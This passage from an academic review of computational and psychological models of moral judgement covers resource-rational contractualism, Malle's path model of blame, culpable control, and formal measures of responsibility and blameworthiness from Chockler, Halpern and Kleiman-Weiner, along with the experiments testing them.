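Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here b is the number of people or groups a reasoner keeps track of plus the number of interactions between them, and H is the number of steps she thinks ahead. The constants α and β set how much effort it takes to represent the situation and to think ahead, and p (at least 1) sets how quickly the effort grows with each extra step.

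The table assumes that α, β and p are all 1, that the reasoner's total cost cannot exceed 120, and that everyone affects everyone else.

| People | Interactions | b | Steps ahead she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 8 | 28 | 36 | 2 |
| 15 | 105 | 120 | 0 |

As the number of people grows, the capacity to think ahead is quickly exhausted. This fits the expectation that people use virtual bargaining only in small groups and switch to a simpler method, such as universalisation, in large ones.

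Thinking too few steps ahead can lead to the wrong decision. In an example about online moderation, a reasoner who looks two steps ahead would punish both the extremists and a user who connects them to moderates. Over ten steps, resentment builds up, and punishing only the extremists is better. Kanwal and colleagues use the term "moral regret" for the loss from such mistakes, compared with what an unlimited reasoner would achieve.

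However, their unlimited reasoner maximises total welfare over time and doesn't bargain. They treat contractualism as one of several shortcuts, suited to cases involving a few people whose objections need careful thought, whereas Levine, Chater and colleagues treat agreement as the ideal that the shortcuts approximate. The cost formula is compatible with either view. It is a simplified model chosen for convenience, and the paper supports it with existing research and a worked example but reports no new test of how people allocate their mental effort.

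### What would count against the theory

Resource-rational contractualism is very hard to refute if any judgement that differs from the ideal bargain can count as a shortcut. It needs to predict which shortcut people will use and when they will abandon it. For instance, people with more time or better information should move closer to the answer that bargaining would give. The weak effects of time pressure and distraction on trolley judgements give this prediction little support, though those experiments weren't designed to detect bargaining.

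The people who forbade Hank to touch his neighbour's property may have imagined a neighbour whom no payment would satisfy. Levine and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by telling them that the neighbour would happily accept the damage for suitable compensation but is away and can't be asked. If they were imagining his objection, more of them should now approve. Those who still refuse are probably following the rule for its own sake.

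In a commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory can't easily explain many ordinary judgements about animals and people not yet born, because neither can take part in a negotiation. An imagined representative could bargain for them, but would have to care about them already, and the agreement wouldn't explain that concern. Lloyd also thinks rival theories based on rules or outcomes can explain more than Levine, Chater and colleagues allow.

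Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), disputes that mental capacity alone determines which method people use. It points to the lasting influence of "model-free" decisions, which rely on the learned values of acts. Cushman's experiments illustrate the problem, because participants were averse to pretend violence even though nobody had any reason to object to it.

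In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to turn the theory into a probabilistic model, which should make it easier to derive testable predictions.

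## Malle's path model of blame

Most of the models described so far judge acts, whereas blame falls on a person, such as a driver who causes an accident or a husband who forgets a birthday. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe what people need to know before they blame someone and the order in which they consider it. Malle and his colleagues think the process is much the same for a killing as for wearing the wrong clothes to the opera, although blame for the clothes needs less justification.

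### What makes a judgement blame

Malle and colleagues treat blame as a judgement of a person for causing or doing something that violates a norm. It relies on social cognition, the ability to work out what other people want, believe and intend. The original purpose of blame is to regulate behaviour, since people who expect blame have a reason to follow the community's norms. Blame also needs warrant, meaning that the person blaming must be able to give grounds for it.

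Anger has no such requirement, because people can be angry at the weather, or angry without knowing why. Judgements of wrongness also need less justification than blame. Someone can call an act wrong and decline to explain, but it would be odd to say that a colleague deserves blame without being able to give a reason.

If so, blame should differ from the trolley verdicts, which most participants in the study by Hauser and colleagues could not adequately justify. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought aloud while comparing two agents and had no trouble explaining why one deserved more blame, though their explanations might still be rationalisations.

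### The path and its two branches

The path model has these steps:

1. The observer detects an event that violates a norm.
2. She considers whether an agent (a person or group) caused it. If not, she may be sad or angry, but she blames nobody.
3. If an agent caused it, she considers whether the agent did so intentionally.
4. If it was intentional, she considers the agent's reasons. Blame is minimal if they justify the act and maximal if they don't.
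5. If it was unintentional, she considers whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation), then whether the agent could have done so (capacity). She blames the agent only if both answers are yes.

Suppose that Monica has a broken arm. The table applies the path to several invented explanations.

| What the observer learns | Where the path leads | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Monica tripped over her own feet | No other agent caused it | None for anyone else |
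| Eric twisted her arm to take her phone | Intentional, for a selfish reason | Very high |
| Eric twisted her arm to stop her stabbing someone | Intentional, for a good reason | Little or none |
| Eric cycled into her while reading a message | Unintentional; he should and could have avoided it | Substantial |
| Eric cycled into her when his new brakes failed without warning | Unintentional; he should have avoided it but couldn't | None |
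| Monica slipped on ice that Eric, a passer-by, could have cleared | Unintentional; he could have prevented it but had no obligation to | None |

If Eric were the building's caretaker, the last explanation would lead to blame, because clearing the ice would be his job. Malle and colleagues count this kind of neglect as a cause. They explain blame for what others do in the same way. A dog's owner, for example, is to blame for a bite if she could and should have kept the dog on a lead.

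The first step seems to need little emotion. Psychopaths, who don't respond emotionally to other people's distress, can still recognise norm violations and tell different kinds apart. So can patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that is also part of the evidence for Greene's theory.

At the second step, the agent must be able to understand norms and control her own behaviour, which rules out infants. Even when several people cause an event, Malle and colleagues expect a modest contribution from the agent to be enough to make the observer ask about intention. People's concept of an intentional act has five parts: the agent wants an outcome, believes the act will bring it about, intends to act, has the skill to do it and is aware of doing it. Observers can recognise a familiar kind of intentional behaviour within a few hundred milliseconds, without checking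 all five parts each time.

Few experiments have tested obligation directly, because most use agents who obviously ought to have prevented the harm. When researchers have varied obligation, participants have blamed people in higher positions more for bad outcomes. The evidence on capacity is better. In one study, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts.

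Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because judging obligation usually takes less information. An observer who knows that someone was driving knows that she should have watched for pedestrians. To decide whether she could have stopped, the observer may also need to know about her speed, her brakes and the light. People can also consider capacity first, since knowing about a danger may create an obligation to take care.

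Observers can skip steps whose answers they already have. The sentence "he forgot his wife's birthday" implies that the lapse was unintentional and that he was obliged to remember. Observers may also fill in answers from what they believe about a person or group, for instance by assuming that a rival always means harm. In their 2012 chapter, Malle and colleagues also allowed for default values, omitted steps and motivated reasoning.

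These allowances make the model more realistic but harder to refute, because neither a very fast judgement nor a missing question counts against it. The clearest evidence against it would be if people who don't yet know what happened regularly asked about someone's reasons before asking whether anyone caused the event.

### The order in which people ask

Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested this order. Their participants read about events that violated norms and had to work out who or what was to blame. In one procedure, participants could ask any question, and the researchers sorted the questions into categories. In the other, the researchers offered particular kinds of information in varying orders and recorded whether participants accepted each offer and how quickly.

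The free questions mostly followed the path. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mainly asked what or who had caused it. Those who knew that an agent had caused it mainly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew that it was intentional mainly asked about the agent's reasons. Questions about unintentional events followed the path less closely. Participants often asked whether the agent could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and whether other people were involved.

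When the researchers offered participants information, they were most likely to accept the kind that came next on the path, and they accepted it fastest. The pattern was the same when participants had only two seconds to respond, so it doesn't seem to depend on slow deliberation.

Part of this order follows from the meanings of the words, since it makes little sense to ask for a person's reasons before knowing that they acted on purpose. The instruction to find out "who or what" was to blame may also have led participants to ask about causes first. The results are good evidence of how people look for missing facts, but weaker evidence of what happens when someone reads a story that gives all the facts at once. Malle and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to study the less deliberate parts of the process.

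Andrew Monroe and Malle tested whether the path branches by measuring how long people took to change their judgements. Participants read a short statement such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame Eric deserved. They could then revise their answer after receiving new information. Some learned whether Eric could have prevented the injury, which keeps them on the unintentional branch. Others learned his reason for breaking her arm, which implies that he did it intentionally and moves them to the intentional branch.

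Both students and members of the public took longer to revise their judgements when they had to change branches. To test whether surprise caused the delay, the researchers made changes of branch far more common than the alternative, but people were still slower to change branches. This fits the model, but a model without a fork might also predict some delay, because someone who learns Eric's reason has to take in both that he meant to do it and why, whereas someone who learns that he could have looked where he was going has only that one fact to take in.

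### How people revise blame

Monroe and Malle also compared how people change their blame ratings after good and bad news about an agent. If people want to blame, they should readily raise a low rating when they learn something damning, but resist lowering a high one when they learn something that excuses the agent. If they follow the evidence, both kinds of news should change their ratings by similar amounts.

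In four studies, the effects were similar for new facts about whether the act was intentional, whether the agent's reasons were good and whether the agent could have prevented the harm. On average, the revised ratings matched those of a control group that had received all the facts together, so people's first impressions had no detectable effect on their final judgements.

This is strong evidence that people can use new facts evenly. But the stories stated those facts outright, and bias can affect judgement more when the facts are uncertain. A juror who dislikes the defendant might accept that an accident deserves less blame than an assault but still decide too quickly that this was an assault.

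### What blaming costs the blamer

Malle and colleagues expect social pressure to keep people to the evidence when they blame someone. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that blaming can harm the critic, the offender and the community. If Monica wrongly accuses Eric, he loses standing, she may lose her credibility or a friend, and their acquaintances may have to take sides. Communities limit this harm by setting standards of evidence and expecting critics to meet them.

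Other people accept an accusation on the grounds in the path model, which are that the accused caused the event, intended it, had no good reason for it, or should and could have prevented it. They can check these grounds, and the accused can dispute them. Anyone who may have to defend an accusation therefore needs to notice and remember these facts, so the social rules for accusing people also shape what accusers privately think. Voiklis and Malle add that the accused must also infer the critic's goals, knowledge and power to impose sanctions before deciding whether to deny or admit the charge.

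Communities also care about who is doing the blaming. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* reports that participants consistently gave low moral standing to critics whose past behaviour showed poor commitment to the rule in question. They generally saw blame from these critics as less effective and less likely to be accepted. Critics who acknowledged their past wrongdoing or expressed guilt regained some of their standing. A critic's standing has no bearing on whether the accused did it, so the path model alone can't predict whether someone will express blame or whether others will accept it.

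If people judge carefully because they need warrant for their blame, they should be less careful when they don't expect anyone to challenge them. Monroe and Malle tested this in their 2019 paper on revising blame. People still revised blame even-handedly while doing a distracting task, but bias could appear when they judged members of another group, presumably because they felt less need to justify themselves. Philip Tetlock has similarly found that people become more punitive when they are outraged or believe that crime is going unchecked, and that having to account for their judgements can correct this.

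The link between social pressure and private judgement is still partly conjecture. Most participants in these experiments rated fictional strangers and risked nothing by being unfair. If social pressure explains why they were careful, being careful must have become a habit that persists in private. Kupfer et al. propose a more flexible system, in which people use information about mental states more or less depending on what they stand to gain or lose. On that view, the full path might be a better description of how people judge a colleague than of how they judge a stranger in the news.

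### Cushman's two processes and the effect of outcomes

Cushman proposes two processes to explain why outcomes affected judgements of blame and punishment more than judgements of wrongness in his study with Jenny the welder. In one, people start with an act and analyse the mental states behind it. In the other, they start with a harm and look for someone who caused it. Judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the first process, whereas judgements of blame and punishment depend on both.

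Malle and colleagues accept that blame and wrongness differ, but they think Cushman's account leaves out too much. It predicts low blame for anything unintentional, although people blame a careless driver far more than an unlucky one. It doesn't separate good reasons for causing harm from bad ones. It also treats all beliefs about harm alike. Jenny's belief that the metal will burn her partner is part of her reason for welding if she wants to burn him. If she doesn't, the same belief shows that she could have prevented the injury.

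Cushman's account explains another of his findings better than the path model does. When someone tried and failed to cause harm, people blamed them less if the same harm then happened in some other way than if it didn't happen. In the path model, the norm violation is the attempt, and the agent's intention and reasons are the same in both cases, so blame should be the same too. But if a separate process starts from the harm, as Cushman proposes, it will find the other cause, which could draw some blame away from the attempt.

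Malle and colleagues argue that outcomes matter less than researchers have often claimed. They cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of the outcome had an average correlation of only 0.17 with blame. If half the participants in a study read about one outcome and half about a more severe one, this correlation means that the two groups' average ratings differ by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. This effect is modest but large enough to matter in a courtroom. Nobes and colleagues (2023) cite the same meta-analysis among studies showing that outcomes strongly affect moral judgements.

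In one well-known story, a homeowner finds a man going through his daughter's dresser and shoots him dead. Participants blamed the homeowner less when the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than when he turned out to be the daughter's boyfriend, fetching some of her clothes. The homeowner knew and did the same things in both versions.

Malle and colleagues reply that the homeowner's belief was true in one version and false in the other. When someone turns out to be wrong, observers may reasonably wonder whether he should have checked. In a 2010 study by Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe, people judged false beliefs to be less justified than true ones, whatever the outcome. When the agent's belief was false in both versions of a comparable story, people assigned about the same blame for bad and neutral outcomes.

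This explains the homeowner's case well, but it can't explain every effect of outcomes. If two poisoners both believe their poison will kill and only one victim dies, people blame the successful poisoner more, even though only that poisoner's belief was true. Malle and colleagues say that a completed crime violates more norms, or more serious ones, than an attempt does. That seems right, but it means that the outcome affects blame directly, at the first step of the path, as well as through what people infer from it about the agent's mind.

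### Does the wish to blame come first?

In the path model, observers blame an agent after considering the facts. In what Malle and colleagues call "blame-early" models, a quick negative evaluation comes first and influences how observers see the facts. The most developed of these is Mark Alicke's culpable control model, in which observers assess how far the agent's mind controlled the behaviour, how far the behaviour controlled the outcome, and how far the agent foresaw or should have foreseen that outcome. But a spontaneous dislike of the agent, the act or the result makes observers want to blame, and this wish biases their assessments. The table shows Malle and colleagues' comparison.

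| | Path model | Culpable control model |
|---|---|---|
| How observers consider the facts | In order | All at once |
| Role of intention | Decides which facts they need next | Adds to the evidence for blame |
| When they weigh the evidence | Before they blame | After a first evaluation |
| Wish to blame | May interfere in some conditions | Generally distorts the evidence |

In Alicke's best-known experiment, a man causes a car accident while speeding home. Participants thought he had played a greater part in causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine rather than a present for his parents. Alicke argues that the motive has no bearing on who caused the crash, so the participants must have been biased. Malle and colleagues reply that a man with cocaine to hide might drive faster and pay less attention. The experiment didn't measure whether participants assumed this.

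They make a similar reply about character. In a study by Alicke and Ethan Zell, people blamed an unpleasant man more than a pleasant one for accidentally punching a woman. In both cases, the man had mistaken a sympathetic exchange between her and her brother for aggression and started a fight. A man who has been rude and pushy all day is less likely to have made an honest mistake, so taking his earlier behaviour into account isn't obviously unfair. Janice Nadler found that character affected blame when different people judged the good and the bad agent, but not when the same people judged both. She suggests that the influence is unconscious and that people correct it once they notice. Malle and colleagues think comparing the two agents helps people see that character made no difference to the outcome.

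In an experiment by Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, participants judged a man whose oxygen tanks exploded in his shed and killed a teenager. They blamed him more when he was a coach illegally supplying his players, and less when he was a father caring for his sick daughter, than when he kept the tanks for his business. Malle and colleagues say a wish to blame can't explain why the father received less blame. Their argument defeats only a narrow version of the theory, because people who sympathise with the father might wish to excuse him.

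Malle's replies share a weakness. Almost anything about a person could be evidence of how carefully he acted, so almost any effect of character can be explained as reasonable inference. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell inference from distortion in experiments with ambiguous stories. They propose a better test, based on the prediction that a general wish to blame should affect every judgement on the path, while inference should be more selective. For example, learning that an agent is caring should change people's view of his motives, while learning that he is physically strong should change their view of what he could have caused.

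The results so far are mixed. In Nadler's experiments, character influenced judgements about the agent's mind but not about causes. In Alicke's experiment, the motive for speeding did influence judgements of cause. The experiment about Melissa's warning shot produced the statistical pattern that Alicke's theory predicts, although its participants gave all their ratings together. It seems likely that people mostly follow the evidence when it is clear and have more scope to follow their dislikes when it isn't. Both theories can accommodate this, but they disagree about which case is normal.

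### Blaming victims and finding causes

*Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) discusses cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. A rapist acts intentionally and without any justification, so the path leads directly to maximal blame for him. Yet some people also blame the victim.

Malle and colleagues cite two findings that suggest how this could happen. Observers who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently thought the attack more preventable and blamed her more. People who saw rape as a sexual act rather than a violent one were also more inclined to see the victim as part of its cause. These observers seem to treat the victim as a second agent and follow the unintentional branch for her. The path model can describe this mistake, but that branch requires an obligation to prevent the event as well as the capacity, and the model doesn't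 explain why anyone would think a crime victim had such an obligation. Researchers could ask people who blame a victim whether they think she had one. If many say no, people can come to blame someone in a way that the model doesn't include.

The victim cases also suggest that thinking about what might have happened can change what people see as a cause. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman and a co-author argue that blame may be part of a repeated, two-way process that depends on causal reasoning and on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise. An observer who thinks "he should have looked" may see Eric's failure to look, rather than Monica's sudden step into the road, as the cause of the collision.

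The path model leaves some room for this. Malle and colleagues say that information, emotion and judgement probably build on one another in cycles, and their experiments on revising blame require people to go back a step. The difference is whether a judgement of blame can change an earlier judgement about causes without any new facts. Alicke's experiment could test this if the story stated the driver's exact speed, what he was looking at and when he braked. If participants still thought the man with the cocaine had done more to cause the crash, careless driving would be a much less plausible explanation.

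### What the model leaves unquantified

An outside researcher could use the path model to predict which question an observer will ask next. The model also predicts some differences in blame, such as more blame for an unjustified act than for a justified one. It can't predict a blame rating, because Malle and colleagues give no formula for how much each answer raises or lowers blame.

Obligation and capacity come in degrees, but the path model doesn't specify how they combine. Suppose one agent has an obligation of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a capacity of 0.3, and another has 0.5 for both. If blame is the product of the two, the first agent deserves slightly more blame (0.27 against 0.25). If blame is limited by whichever is lower, the second deserves more (0.5 against 0.3). Both rules are consistent with the path model, since each gives no blame when obligation or capacity is zero.

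The model also needs thresholds, because Malle and colleagues suggest that observers settle each question once the probability of a yes is high enough, then move on. If the threshold for intention were 80%, an observer who was 79% sure that Eric meant to break Monica's arm would keep looking for evidence or treat it as an accident, while one who was 81% sure would start asking about his reasons. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model includes the probability of harmful intent in the final score without applying a threshold, so a small change in certainty makes only a small change in the verdict. Researchers could compare the two models by raising the evidence of intention in small steps and checking whether blame rises steadily or jumps.

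The model also leaves open which event the observer is judging. Peter, the drunk driver from Cushman's example, drank and drove on purpose but killed the girl by accident. The first event belongs on the intentional branch and the second on the unintentional one. He deserves blame for both, but the path has no rule for adding the blame together. The same difficulty arises when a plan succeeds by accident. Suppose George is about to stab an enemy when a jogger knocks into him, and he falls forward and kills the enemy. In experiments with such stories, people blamed the agent somewhat less than if the plan had worked as intended. Malle and colleagues explain that George's intention and the death are the same as in an ordinary murder, but the movement that connects them is unintentional. This explains why blame decreases, but to predict by how much, the model would need separate weights for the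 intention, the movement and the death.

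## Measuring degrees of responsibility and blame

Malle's path model orders the questions people ask but doesn't turn the answers into a number. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and several colleagues have used causal models to define numerical measures of responsibility and blame. Psychologists have compared one of these measures with people's ratings.

### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and equations that state what depends on what. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle. The variable S is 1 if she throws and 0 if she doesn't, and B is 1 if the bottle shatters and 0 if it doesn't. One equation connects them:

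B = S

To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we set S to 0 and solve for B, which gives 0. The bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw was a cause of its shattering. The equation works in only one direction. Wrapping the bottle in steel would set B to 0 without changing whether Suzy threw.

This test fails if there is a backup. Suppose Billy is waiting with his own rock and will throw it if Suzy doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, so by this test she didn't cause it. Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, proposed a definition that deals with such cases. It lets us change whether Suzy throws while holding fixed the fact that Billy didn't. With that fact fixed, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause.

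### How close an act came to being decisive

Something either is a cause or isn't, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's act decisive. If the act wasn't a cause at all, the degree is 0. In a 6–5 vote, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have had to switch sides before one voter could tip the balance.

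| Vote | k | Responsibility of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

Under this measure, the voters' total responsibility varies from vote to vote. It is 6 in the 6–5 vote but less than 2 in the 11–0 vote.

The measure also counts changes without considering how large or likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses voters who control different numbers of votes. Suppose one supporter of the winner has 1,000 votes and another has one. If the 1,000-vote supporter can split her votes, one change (a 500–500 split) would make the other supporter's vote decisive. The other supporter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, which seems far too high. A modeller can rule out such splits, but must then decide which changes are too far-fetched to count.

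The choice of variables matters too. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and hers arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1, because we can hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit. But this requires imagining that Billy, who never misses, throws alone and misses. If the modeller excludes that possibility, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2.

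### Blame as expected responsibility

Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the agent's expected responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance of a 6–5 win and a 70% chance of an 11–0 win. Her degree of blame for the result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/6, or about 0.42.

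Degrees of responsibility and blame can differ sharply. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An agent's own beliefs aren't always the right ones to use when calculating blame. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If he had no idea that the drug was dangerous, his blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have read about the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high by the beliefs he would have had if he had done so. This is the question of obligation from the path model, and whoever supplies the probabilities for the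 formula has to answer it.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, though they think moral questions require both. They use their measure of responsibility to check computer systems, for example to see how much a system depends on any one component.

### Adding alternatives and their cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from how much an act raised the chance of a bad outcome compared with an alternative:

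δ = max(0, P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | alternative))

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

Blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost might be effort, danger or distress, and is 0 if the alternative would have cost no more than the act. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives. The cost matters because people don't usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could only have saved him by giving up his own life.

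The number N must be larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less costs count. The Bystander case has two equations: the five die if the agent doesn't throw the switch, and the one man dies if she does. Suppose throwing the switch would cause her distress worth 2 units and doing nothing would cost her nothing.

| N | Blameworthiness for the five deaths if she does nothing | Blameworthiness for the one death if she throws the switch |
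|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 |

In both columns, δ is 1 because her choice determines who dies. Only the first column depends on N, since throwing the switch was the costly option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and call the size of the reduction somewhat subjective. Because the modeller chooses both N and what counts as a cost, the formula could match a wide range of ratings of the agent who does nothing. A test would therefore have to fix N in advance or estimate it from other cases.

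The second column looks wrong as a measure of blame, because most people think the agent is allowed to throw the switch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that "responsible" might be a better word for what they measure. Their formula measures blame for one outcome at a time, not for the act as a whole. If five people will die whatever the agent does, and throwing a switch would cut a sixth person's risk of death from 100% to 20%, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if we ignore costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

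If the formula for blame were also used for praise, it would give Bob full credit for Tom's being alive, since Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, such as doing nothing, and give no praise for outcomes that the agent didn't intend.

### Their definition of intention

Blameworthiness does not include intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately, using a test much like the deletion test in the 2015 model. An agent intended an outcome if, with that outcome fixed at the value her act would give it, some alternative act would serve her at least as well. In the Bystander case, this test gives the same result as the deletion test.

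Testing one outcome at a time can give the wrong answer about what an agent intends. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He would therefore seem to intend neither death. The definition avoids this by using the smallest set of outcomes, here both deaths, that would remove his reason to act if all of them were going to happen anyway.

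A further condition deals with failure. A surgeon operates on a cancer patient, who then dies. She meant to affect whether the patient lived, but the outcome she intended was a cure, the best one she thought possible.

Unlike the 2015 model, this one lets the modeller choose which alternatives to compare with the act. Suppose a man saves George when he could have saved Tom and Jim, because saving the two would have ruined his new shoes. If the modeller compares his act only with doing nothing, the man intends only to save George. If the modeller also includes saving Tom and Jim, the man intends to protect his shoes as well. People would probably blame him for that second intention, but the modeller can identify it with this definition only by first knowing which alternatives the man ought to have considered.

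The problem of closeness remains, because the modeller has to decide whether hitting the man on the looping track and killing him are one event or two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating them as one if the agent can't imagine hitting him without killing him. This is a reasonable guide, but it requires knowing how the agent thinks.

### Lucky guesses and skilful saves

None of these definitions came from experiments on blame. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) used Chockler and Halpern's measure as one part of a psychological model meant to explain why people sometimes give more credit for an unexpected choice and sometimes less.

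In their first experiment, 41 people judged goalkeepers and 42 judged contestants in a game show. Each goalkeeper knew how often the striker shot to either side and chose which way to dive. Each contestant guessed which of two colours a spinner would land on. The choices had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. When a choice failed, people in both groups blamed the agent more if it had been unlikely to work. When an unlikely choice succeeded, goalkeepers got more credit than for a likely one, but contestants got less.

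Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this by what an observer can learn about the agent from a choice. Someone who saves an unlikely shot may have read the striker's movements, while someone who bets on the smaller part of a spinner has probably just made a bad bet. In the model, an observer uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether the agent is skilled, average or unskilled, then works out how often the agent will succeed in future. The agent gets credit for a good outcome if this expectation rises, and blame for a bad one if it falls.

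A second experiment, with 82 people, measured these estimates directly. After an unlikely success, participants gave a goalkeeper a 62% chance of being skilled and a 12% chance of being unskilled, compared with 51% and 22% for a contestant. In the fitted model, skilled agents succeed 81% of the time, average ones 58% and unskilled ones 19%, so an observer should expect the goalkeeper to succeed about 68% of the time in future and the contestant about 61%. This time the researchers had told everyone that some contestants could foresee the spinner's result. Contestants now got about the same credit for likely and unlikely guesses, as the model predicted.

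The third experiment also tested whether it mattered that the choice made a difference to the outcome. Forty-one participants judged gardeners who chose between two fertilisers, one with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and the other with a 70% chance. The participants also learned what the unchosen fertiliser would have done. They blamed and credited gardeners more when the other choice would have changed the result, especially if the gardener had picked the fertiliser that was less likely to work. When both fertilisers would have had the same result, the model gives the choice a value of 1/2, because one change would have made it decisive.

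The full model adds this value to the change in expectation. The table shows how well several models predicted average ratings (from 0 to 100) in the last two experiments. The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expectation and closeness to decisive | 0.86 | 10.6 |
| Change in expectation only | 0.70 | 26.9 |
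| Closeness to decisive only | 0.63 | 14.2 |
| Whether the choice was the best bet, and whether it worked | 0.66 | 14.6 |

Both parts of the model clearly help, but there were only 24 average ratings to predict, and the full model's correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 across most of the splits. The model also relied on the participants' own estimates of each agent's skill, so the results support the link from those estimates to credit and blame more than the model's account of how people form the estimates. No one in these stories did anything immoral, so a moral version would need to replace skill with traits such as honesty or concern for others.

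### Responsibility in a committee

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) extended the model to groups in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. Participants read about five politicians voting on a policy and were told each politician's party, which party supported the policy and how many votes the policy needed to pass. In the first experiment, 40 people saw 27 such votes and rated how surprising and how important one politician's vote was.

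The model treats a surprising vote as evidence of the politician's own preferences. It predicts each vote from the politician's party and the policy's quality, which it infers from how the others voted. Its predictions correlated with people's surprise ratings at 0.98. Predictions from party alone reached 0.95, so inferring the policy's quality improved the fit only slightly, though a formal comparison favoured including it. For instance, people were more surprised when a politician was the only one to support the other party's policy than when one colleague also supported it.

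The importance ratings tested Chockler and Halpern's measure more directly. In these four votes, the policy passed:

| Votes needed | Votes in favour | Degree of responsibility of each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 |

People's ratings mostly followed the last column. They rated a vote that was one change away from being decisive about 32 points more important, on a 100-point scale, than one that was four changes away. But they also rated the only vote in favour about 22 points higher than one of five necessary votes, although the formula gives both a value of 1. Langenhoff and colleagues therefore added a rule that importance falls as more people contribute to the outcome. The rule fits the ratings but doesn't follow from the formula.

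Ratings of surprise and importance from this experiment accurately predicted judgements of responsibility in a second one. This is better evidence than a correlation between ratings by the same people, who might make their answers consistent with each other. Two later experiments extended the model to moral responsibility. One compared a vote on changing the font of documents with a vote on introducing corporal punishment in schools. Importance had more influence on judgements of how responsible a politician was, while surprise had more influence on judgements of how wrong the vote was. This resembles Cushman's finding that the outcome affects judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness, since importance concerns the outcome and surprise concerns the person.

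### Learning a model of blame from data

These models need someone to write the equations and probabilities for every case. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) tried to learn them from records of decisions. Their program learns how likely each outcome is after each choice, in a form that allows fast calculation. It can also estimate how much people value the outcomes, by assuming that they choose an option more often when its expected results are better. It then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

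They tried it on simulated decisions about lung cancer, records of a game about managing a team, and a survey of trolley problems. The survey asked people whether they would do nothing, throw a switch, push whoever was on the side track, or sacrifice themselves. It produced 360 answers, 12 for each combination of potential victims.

In one query, a hundred people are on the main track, and the agent can't tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or her family. When the chance that they are her family rises from 30% to 60%, her blameworthiness for her family's deaths if she throws the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. Her blameworthiness for the hundred deaths if she does nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving the hundred is now more likely to kill her family.

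These changes are in sensible directions, but they mostly follow from the formula. The survey asked what people would do, not whom they would blame, so it can't show that the scores match human blame. Hammond and Belle also set N by hand, at 1 for these queries and 0.762 for another.

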